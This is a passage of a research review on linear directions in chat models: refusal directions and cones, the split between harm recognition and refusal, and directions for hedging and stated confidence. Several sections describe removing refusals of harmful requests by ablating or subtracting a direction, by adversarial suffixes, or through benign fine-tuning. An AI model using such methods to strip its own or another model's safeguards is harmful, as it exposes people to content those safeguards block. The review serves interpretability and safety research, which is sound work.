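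In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found a smaller effect in a replication on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of ordinary requests stayed at 0%. They chose the direction that best separated refused requests from answered ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose the one with the strongest effect when removed. This may explain some of the difference, because the direction that best predicts refusal may not be the one that best controls it.

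Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that refusal has a shared direction even in mixture-of-experts models. Many recent models use this design, which replaces the single MLP in each layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Tokens therefore take different routes, which could in principle have prevented a shared direction. Subtracting a difference-in-means vector still increased harmful compliance in all three models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Steering with vectors from the experts' outputs alone reproduced between half and about three quarters of the effect on average, so part of the signal probably lies outside the experts.

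Marbut and colleagues subtracted the vector instead of ablating the direction, so their results are weaker evidence on whether refusal requires it. One of their models, OLMoE, complied with most harmful requests before any steering, which left little refusal to remove. In the other two models, safety-related system prompts weakened the effect of subtracting the vector, though less than they had in Llama 2.

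The result is less clear for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first word, but a reasoning model can do so later. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. In all four models they studied, answers from the same chain varied much less in whether they refused than answers that shared only the prompt. The chain of thought therefore influences whether the model refuses, and the prompt alone doesn't always determine it.

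Ablating the direction still increased compliance with harmful requests in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in earlier chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by a relative 5–30%. Losses that large make it harder to tell whether ablation removed refusal specifically or disrupted the reasoning that led to it. The evidence that refusal depends on the direction is therefore weaker for reasoning models, which developers now favour.

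Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger models or to proprietary frontier models. The replications don't resolve this, because they all use open models of modest size.

### Readability and uniqueness

Some of the best evidence that refusal can be read from one direction comes from cases where a harmful request fails to trigger a refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request when added to the end of it. Across 128 harmful requests, the model's activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and adding a random string of the same length made little difference. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests, although the harmful text was still in the prompt. The alignment therefore tracked whether the model refused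 more closely than whether the request was harmful. This result comes from one suffix and one small model.

The format of a question can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested models on questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations aligned more with the refusal direction on open-ended questions that the model refused than on multiple-choice questions. The difference in Qwen3-8B was in the same direction but close to zero. Removing the refusal direction made refusal less likely on the open-ended questions and barely changed the probability of the correct letter on the multiple-choice ones. This suggests that the edit affected refusal and not the model's knowledge.

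Arditi and colleagues kept only the best candidate direction for each model, so their original experiment didn't test whether others would also have worked. Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as ambiguity, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have geometrically different directions. A model can also depend on more than one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that produced models with four to six directions each, and adding any one of them could make the model refuse many harmless requests.

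## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues described their refusal direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Even if that is right, it may not be the only such direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever its components along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 1.5. A harmful request produces a component of 1 along each, for a total of 2, so the model refuses. Ablating either direction reduces the total to 1, and the model complies. A harmless request produces 0 along both, and adding 2 along either one makes the model refuse. Each direction passes both the ablation test and the addition test, so a researcher who had found one would have no sign that the other existed.

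### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The objective rewarded the same three effects that Arditi and colleagues had used to select directions. They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimised directions stopped refusals about as often as ablating the difference in means, and lowered scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark by less.

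The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N. The cone they span is the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The definition excludes negative coefficients because steering along −b₁ would push the model away from refusal. A cone is called a concept cone if every direction in it controls the same behaviour. To find one, Wollschläger and colleagues repeatedly sampled directions from a candidate cone and adjusted the basis vectors until both the samples and the basis vectors had the desired effects.

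"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, based on ablating 256 sampled directions from each cone. Every direction in a cone is supposed to control refusal, but this holds less well for the larger cones. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B the weakest samples became much worse at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones. The paper suggests this is because their activations are larger. An activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

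Even in large cones, adding a sampled direction caused refusals more reliably than ablating one stopped them. Simple geometry may explain part of this difference. If a model used only one direction, d, in the middle of a five-dimensional cone, so that d = (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5, each basis vector would have a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with d. Adding a vector along b₁ would push the activation along d by 45% of the vector's length, which may be enough to cause a refusal. Ablating b₁ from an activation that lies along d would remove only a fifth of its component along d. A direction can therefore cause refusals just by overlapping with d, but overlap is a poor explanation for a large effect of ablation. The ablation results are thus better evidence for a real cone, but they weaken as dimensions are added.

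Some evidence suggests that the directions within a cone have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each of a few directions separately and keeping the best answer to each prompt overcame more refusals than sampling the same number of answers with one direction ablated. The advantage disappeared with many attempts.

### Perpendicular but not independent

The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, so it is tempting to treat them as separate mechanisms. At the layer where the ablation takes place, they are indeed separate. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

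rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx − (rᵀv)(vᵀx) = rᵀx

Ablating a direction v can change the component along another direction r in later layers, even if the two are perpendicular, because those layers read the edited activation. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along both v and r, and the next layer reads the component along v and adds the same amount along r. The component along r normally rises to 2, but it stays at 1 if the experimenter ablates v first.

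Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised a refusal direction under the constraint that it be perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that ablating either of the two weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

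cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with λ ablated, μ)

The ablation also applies at the earlier layers, so the condition covers both direct and indirect effects. The researchers trained directions to satisfy this condition approximately, on harmful requests and over the first 90% of the layers.

This search produced several directions per model that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Ablating any of them reduced refusal more than ablating a random direction did, although each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar gain.

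The results of Wollschläger and colleagues fit their conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but they also fit a single mechanism with several inputs. Representationally independent directions don't influence each other, but they may still contribute to the same later computation, as the two components do in the example with a threshold of 1.5. Even with a single mechanism, removing more inputs will bring more requests below the threshold if requests differ in how far they exceed it.

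Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions on compliant answers generated by ablating the difference-in-means direction and refusals generated by adding it. In effect, they searched for other ways to reproduce what that direction does. They acknowledge that training every direction on the same targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be.

Makelov and colleagues were concerned that optimising for an effect can also uncover a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues found that text alone could strongly reduce the model's activity along one of their independent directions. With the adversarial suffixes they trained to do this, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. But they also trained the suffixes to produce compliance directly, so the 36% may not be due to the direction alone.

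However, the original method can miss usable directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate met the selection criteria of Arditi and colleagues, whereas optimisation found many usable directions. The number of directions a study reports therefore depends heavily on how it searched.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, a model may decline to answer "Why did you hit me?" because it has no body, or to transcribe a recording because it can only process text. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of request. Most concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four covered requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed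 to it as if it were human, and one came from a test of unnecessary refusals. Each direction was the difference in means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, all from 2024 or earlier.

In Gemma, the cosine similarities between directions for different refusal categories have a median of 0.57 across the 55 pairs, and nearly half are above 0.6, though Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. The directions for hate speech and crime were close to identical (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and unnecessary refusals were nearly perpendicular (−0.06). Random variation in the prompts can't easily explain the differences, since repeated samples from the same category gave directions with similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

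A cosine similarity near 0.5 is less informative than it looks, because ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and for harmless requests are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is exactly 0.5. This can happen even if the two categories have nothing in common except that both differ from ordinary harmless requests.

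Joad and colleagues next added each direction while the models responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They had chosen the requests so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of both groups. Most directions had a similar effect in the other two models, although the one for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and barely changed Qwen's refusal rate. Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single control knob that raises refusal of harmful and harmless requests together.

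The similarity is partly due to the high strength at which the directions were applied, because once a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests must both be close to 100%. At a lower strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 92% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, while the direction for unqualified professional advice made it refuse 98% and 82%. The paper acknowledges that the results become nearly identical at high strength but differ at moderate strength.

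The directions differed most clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for humanising requests replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced a reply that the question made no sense. An automated judge classified all of Gemma's refusals under the first direction as appeals to the model's own limitations, and 76% of those under the second as failures to understand the request. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where many directions unrelated to safety still led to talk of harm or ethics.

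### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions can have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights are zero. The dictionary entries are called features, and they often have recognisable meanings. For each category, the researchers ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones.

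One study describes a core of features shared by all categories of refusal and a tail of features specific to a few. Some shared features responded to harmful or prohibited content, while specific features responded to requests such as those for exact predictions or audio transcription. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests together, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

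The size of the core is uncertain. Between 878 and 893 of each category's 1,000 top-ranked features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But features are rarely active, so a list that long could include many that never fired on the prompts. Those features would tie with a score of zero and could appear in every list without being related to refusal.

A small calculation shows how a shared core could make directions interchangeable when a researcher adds them but not when a researcher ablates them. Let the direction for category k be rₖ = s + tₖ, where s is the shared part and tₖ the specific part, and let all these parts be perpendicular and of length 1. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding any rₖ adds the whole of s, so each of them can cause a refusal, and tₖ affects its style. Now take a request from category 2, whose activation includes s + t₂,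 and ablate the direction for category 1:

(s + t₂) − ½(s + t₁) = ½s + t₂ − ½t₁

Half of the shared part, s, survives, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Ablating the average of all the category directions would work better because, in this example, it removes s completely for every category included in the average.

Each of the 11 directions was sufficient to make Gemma refuse, but none was necessary for most of its refusals. When Joad and colleagues ablated the directions one at a time and tested on requests from all categories, no ablation removed more than about 14% of refusals. In Qwen, however, ablating any one of a few directions, each from a single category, removed about half of the refusals or more.

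A separate test ablated a safety-derived direction and gave Gemma 47 requests per category that it had previously refused. Gemma no longer refused any of the requests about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of those in the four categories unrelated to safety. The safety direction evidently contributes to refusals in those four categories, but they also depend on something else. Llama and Qwen kept 11% to 49% of refusals in these categories, but this is harder to interpret because the requests were ones that Gemma, not those models, had originally refused.

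The evidence from mixed prompts for a common core is less clear than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports that ablating a direction built from all 11 categories removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. In the appendix, however, the Qwen figure comes from a direction built on a single safety dataset, and the other two come from the best runs using refusals chosen for being clear-cut. Simply mixing three prompts from each category removed an average of 35% of refusals in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. Each model has a broadly effective direction, but mixing sources was not enough to find it and, in Qwen, was not necessary.

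### Recognising harm without refusing

Refusal of harmful requests alone may also involve more than one representation, because a model has to recognise harm before it can refuse because of it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, locates harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the chat template. Their conference slides give a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. They looked at these positions because deleting the template tokens after a request made models much less likely to refuse it, which suggests that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens.

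The harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while the refusal directions were more consistent. This is compatible with Joad and colleagues' results, since most of their safety directions were also similar to each other, and the large differences appeared once they included refusals unrelated to safety.

Zhao and colleagues also examined jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some suppressed the refusal signal, but the model's activations at the request still grouped with those for harmful requests. A classifier based on this grouping caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and describes training that couples the two directions so that the model more reliably refuses requests it recognises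 as harmful.

The separation also persists after further training. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed how they represented harmfulness. The best evidence comes from a study of benign fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary data such as general instructions or maths problems. This often weakens a model's refusals, but a lower refusal rate doesn't show whether the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones or has merely stopped acting on the difference.

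In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. They trained linear probes for harmfulness on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. This tests whether harmfulness remains readable in the same way as before, since a new probe could have found it in a new form.

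Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 versions, meaning that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. At the last token of the request, the probes still worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, including in a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared at the template's last token, just before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests as the gap between their average probe scores, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained:

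| Position of the probe | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the chat template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Among the versions of each original model, every version with weakened refusal had lost more separation between harmful and harmless requests at the template than any version that kept its refusal. The requests that the models went on to answer had also moved furthest towards the harmless side. For example, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on general instructions complied with a request for tools to scrape email addresses. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, this request fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template but rose from 0.84 to 0.90 at its own last token.

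The directions used in earlier work showed the same pattern. In the versions with weakened refusal, the difference in means at the template, which corresponds to the refusal direction, kept a median of 0.43 of its separation. The difference in means at the request, which corresponds to the harmfulness direction, kept 1.01.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of prompts, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models. The models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the template. Cao and colleagues also make no causal claim. Their probes show that information about harm remains available but not whether the model uses it, and the change at the template could accompany the loss of refusal without causing it.

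None of this contradicts the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. On that account, the model recognises harm, which activates the refusal direction, which leads to a refusal. Such a model would need separate representations of harmfulness and refusal, and ablating the refusal direction would leave its recognition of harm intact. Steering along the harmfulness direction also causes refusals, which fits this account. A more direct test would add the harmfulness direction while ablating the refusal direction. If refusals still occurred, the harmfulness direction would have to be causing them by another route.

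The separation does rule out treating the refusal direction as the model's representation of harm. In an example from the slides by Zhao and colleagues, the model normally answered "Certainly" when asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, but it answered "No" after they added the refusal direction. The direction probably just made the word "No" more likely, since pushing a model towards refusal is unlikely to make it represent bombs as harmless.

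### One control, several representations

In many chat models, researchers can stop most refusals of plainly harmful requests by ablating one direction, so "a single direction" is still accurate as a description of how refusal can be controlled. This does not show that refusal has only one representation, that no other direction would work, or that the chosen direction controls every kind of refusal.

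Whether refusal is controlled by one direction or several affects how to interpret the side effects of ablation. If there were only one, its side effects would be unavoidable when removing refusal by ablation. If there are several to choose from, the side effects may be specific to the direction the researcher picked, and ablating another might stop the same refusals without them.

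## Hedging and expressed confidence

The strongest evidence that a single direction can control a behaviour concerns refusal. Hedging is a natural second case, because researchers can sort answers into hedged and unhedged ones and take the difference between their average activations, just as they do with harmful and harmless requests. But hedging is harder to define than refusal, because a model can be uncertain in several ways and only some of them show in its wording.

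### Four measures of uncertainty

Hedges are expressions such as "maybe" and "I think". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that one function of hedges is to make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty by its effect on a listener. If someone answers the question C with the words U, and P is the claim that the answer makes, then

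VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. Their example is the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" The replies "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" and "Bournemouth" make the same claim. If a listener gives the claim a 50% chance after the first reply and a 95% chance after the second, their verbal uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.05.

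Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of the answers varies when the model gets the same question repeatedly. Ji and colleagues sample ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. When they asked Llama 3.1 which famous piece the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains, its ten answers fell into ten groups. One was correct ("Flight of the Bumblebee"), and another attributed the opera to Verdi.

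Researchers also use two other measures, which are easy to confuse with these:

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | Bournemouth example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal uncertainty | Judge how doubtful the wording sounds | "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" |
| Semantic uncertainty | Sample many answers and compare their meanings | Bournemouth once, another city the next time |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | "70%" |
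| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave the answer's tokens | 0.4 for the tokens of "Bournemouth" |

None of the four shows whether the answer is right. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama 3.1 kept arriving at 6, so its semantic uncertainty was 0, even though the correct answer is two thirds. Verbal uncertainty also depends on the reader, because people interpret words like "likely" differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents it as a spread of perceived probabilities instead of one number.

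In Llama 3.1 8B, verbal and semantic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on a second and 0.05 on a third. The lowest figure partly reflects how semantic uncertainty is calculated. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times is verbally very uncertain, but its answers all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is 0. The opposite mismatch is more worrying. Ji and colleagues found that many hallucinations, meaning false answers presented as fact, occurred when the model gave a different answer each time but sounded sure of all of them.

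### The verbal uncertainty direction

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction behind verbal uncertainty in three chat models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used three sets of short factual questions. TriviaQA comes from trivia enthusiasts, NQ-Open from real search queries, and PopQA from a database of facts about people, places and other things.

The researchers first asked each model to answer in at most one sentence and to hedge if it was unsure. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then scored how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and they defined verbal uncertainty as one minus this score. They averaged the scores over several answers to each question and selected the questions with the highest and lowest averages. For every layer, they computed the difference in means between the two groups at the last token of the question and rescaled it to length 1.

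From the middle layers onwards, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters, and the directions from the three question sets had high cosine similarity. The direction also changed little when other models judged the answers, or when the researchers scored answers by how closely they resembled stock phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine". This matters because a single judge's scores might have reflected some other property of the text.

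Adding the direction made answers express more uncertainty in all three models, and subtracting it made them express less. Larger multiples had larger effects. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two question sets. Qwen2.5 responded much less to a given multiple. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its larger activations, since its clusters lie further apart and a vector of length 1 covers less of the distance between them.

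It is less certain what the direction represents. The two groups contained different questions, so the difference in means may partly reflect how obscure the questions were. Adding a signal for obscurity would also make a model hedge, much as adding a signal for harm makes it refuse.

The direction may also have more to do with declining to answer than with hedging. Under the judge's instructions, an answer beginning "I'm not really sure about this" scores 0.4 for verbal uncertainty, and "I don't know" scores 1. For their later experiments, Ji and colleagues took the uncertain group from questions with an average score of at least 0.9, which a question can hardly reach unless the model declines to answer it nearly every time.

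### Calibration and its price

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make a model sound doubtful when its answers vary. Their method, Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration, adds the direction with a strength that depends on the question x:

α(x) = SU(x) − VU(x), limited to between 0 and a maximum set for each model

Here SU is the semantic entropy divided by its largest possible value. If ten answers have an entropy of 1.42, SU is 1.42/2.30, or about 0.62. If their average verbal uncertainty is 0.10, the strength is 0.52. The method applies no push on questions where the model already sounds doubtful enough, and it never makes a model sound more certain.

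The table shows average percentages over the three question sets, before and after calibration. A confident hallucination is a wrong answer with low verbal uncertainty. A refusal here means declining to answer, usually for lack of knowledge.

| Model | Confident hallucinations | All hallucinations | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
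| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

The intervention causes a small loss of correct answers but a sizeable rise in refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of that fall, 3.4 points came from wrong answers that were now hedged. The other 6.7 points, about two thirds of the improvement, came from answering less often, with a net fall in wrong answers of any kind matched by a rise in refusals. In Qwen2.5 and the larger Llama, hedged wrong answers accounted for more than half of the improvement. Refusals rose most for Mistral on PopQA, from 15.4% to 43.6%.

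In two of the paper's examples, hedging replaces a correct answer. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, a model correctly named the Harlem River. With a small push it said it was uncertain but still gave the name, and with a push ten times as strong it replied that it was "unable to verify the name of the third river". The other question was about the winner of the 2013 Grand National. The sampled answers shown all named the right horse, Auroras Encore, but differed on the jockey and the winning time. This raised the semantic entropy to 1.83, and the calibrated model declined to answer.

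Some of the benefit also has nothing to do with the direction. Ji and colleagues repeated the intervention on Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors, applied to the same detected hallucinations at the same strength:

| Confident hallucinations (%) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.3 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Random vectors | 20.1 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| Verbal uncertainty direction | 19.0 | 26.2 | 21.6 |

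Random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction on TriviaQA but well under half on the other two datasets, so the direction has a specific effect on those two. Random vectors may have an effect because a model often favours a wrong answer only weakly, so almost any disturbance will change the answer.

### The missing ablation

Ji and colleagues write that verbal uncertainty "is mediated by a single direction" and compare it to refusal, but their experiments differ from those behind the refusal claim. Arditi and colleagues both added the refusal direction and ablated it, and the ablation used one vector throughout the network. Ji and colleagues added and subtracted multiples of a verbal uncertainty direction, using a separate direction at each layer, 17 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe subtraction as "removing" the feature, but it is steering with a negative strength and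 does not project the direction out of the activations.

Their results therefore support sufficiency, because pushing along the direction changes how doubtful the model sounds, but they don't establish necessity. Ablation would test necessity because, unlike subtraction, it erases the differences between questions along the direction. If the ablated model still hedged on obscure questions but not on easy ones, the distinction would have to come from something other than this direction. If its hedging stopped, or no longer depended on the question, and ablating random directions had no such effect, the evidence that the direction mediates hedging would be about as strong as the evidence that a single direction mediates refusal.

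No published study appears to have removed a single linear direction for hedging or stated confidence and measured the side effects. In the closest experiment, reported in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) removed a group of features from Qwen3-4B. They gave the model 450 short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the red and white boxes are both ruled out, the pencil is in the blue one, but if only the white box is ruled out, the pencil might be in the blue one.

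The researchers tested three ways for the model to express uncertainty: completing a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", answering "I don't know", and rating its confidence from 1 to 5. When the evidence left the answer open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it chose a word, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a rating. A model that hedges well in words can therefore still give very poor confidence ratings.

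To find the source of these responses, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate the computation of an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation. They picked 20 features, from ten middle layers, that were more active when the answer was open and that pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Setting all 20 to zero reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%, and the model made confident statements instead. Suppressing random features had no effect, and suppressing the top 20 certainty features left the model's correct statements of certainty at 100%. The researchers conclude that certainty is this model's default and that a small set of features overrides it.

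This is good evidence that hedging in Qwen3-4B depends on a small set of features that can be removed. It doesn't show that one direction is enough, because 20 features in ten layers can span many directions. The test was also favourable, because the researchers selected features partly for their effect on the choice between "might" and "is", and then measured that choice on the same stories they had used for the selection.

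Boosting the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. The authors suggest that the model already favoured "5" too strongly for the features to change its rating.

The effect also depended on how probable the event in the question was. Mazzaccara and colleagues asked about 70 probable events, such as starting a fire with kindling, and 70 improbable ones, such as chopping a carrot with a sword. On probable events, boosting the features moved some answers from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and stronger boosts had no further effect. On improbable events, the shift kept growing with the boost, and some answers became "very uncertain". The features seem to amplify doubt where there is already some reason for it, rather than increase hedging equally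 on all questions.

### Confidence as a number

Studies of stated confidence have also relied mainly on steering. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a direction that changes the confidence a model reports as a percentage. On TriviaQA questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reported an average confidence of 48.1%. Adding the direction at three quarters of a typical activation's length raised the average to 87.7%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 17.8%.

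Miao and Ungar also trained one linear probe to predict the reported percentage and another to predict how often the model answered correctly. The two probe directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, and they conclude that a model holds information about its own accuracy which it fails to report. The angle depends on the method. When they compared differences in means instead of probe weights, the similarity reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. Steering confidence in this combined task had the side effect of lowering accuracy, which fell more the further they moved the stated percentage.

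Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model's stated confidence rating is distinct from both hedging and token probability. They checked that the short answers in their data contained no hedges, so their steering directions could not simply encode cautious wording. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just after the answer also predicted the rating better than token probabilities alone did. Replacing the activation at that position with an average one only partly disrupted the rating. This replacement removes everything specific to the question at one position and layer, so it is cruder than ablating a direction, and the rating may have partly survived because the same information was copied elsewhere.

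Calibration can also improve while a model's stated confidence becomes less informative. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) subtracted an overconfidence direction from the outputs of ten components of a small Llama model. On PopQA, expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a strength of 0.5 and to 0.020 at 0.6. But the Brier score, an error measure that also penalises failing to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.146 to 0.161 between those two strengths. A model that gave every answer the same confidence rating could have no calibration error, provided the rating matched its overall accuracy.

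Steering a model along a confidence direction can change how it reasons as well as how it rates its confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These models often reach an answer and then backtrack with a word such as "Wait", even though about 87% of their chains of thought contain only one distinct answer. The researchers computed a confidence direction from the models' ratings of their own answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering towards confidence partway through a chain of thought also made the models backtrack less. On average, they proposed an answer about four fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

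A direction computed from backtracking controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but barely moved the ratings. Switching from negative to positive steering changed the rating by 4.3 to 6.1 points with the confidence direction and by only 0.6 to 1.2 points with the backtracking direction. The confidence direction therefore has a wider influence, as it would if the models used it to determine when to stop.

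*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar link in Gemma 4 31B, where steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed whether the model answered or abstained. *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that such directions may be part of a more general one representing whether the model is on the right track. If so, ablating a "confidence" direction could disturb much more than the model's tone.

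### Ambiguity directions and their random controls

A model may also have reason for doubt because the question is unclear. "Where is the bank?" could refer to a river or to a financial institution. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) pairs ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites and takes the difference in means for each of four kinds of ambiguity. The sentences in each pair have nearly the same content, so pairing them controls for the subject of a question better than comparing different questions does.

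Steering along these directions had a selective but weak effect on whether models judged a sentence ambiguous. With one direction added, a model asked when the current Dalai Lama was born remarked that several people have held the title. Steering improved calibration only sporadically, so Nikas and colleagues turned to training. Their method, DART, fine-tunes the model and penalises changes to its activations outside the space that the ambiguity directions span:

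loss = (1 − λ) × task loss + λ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

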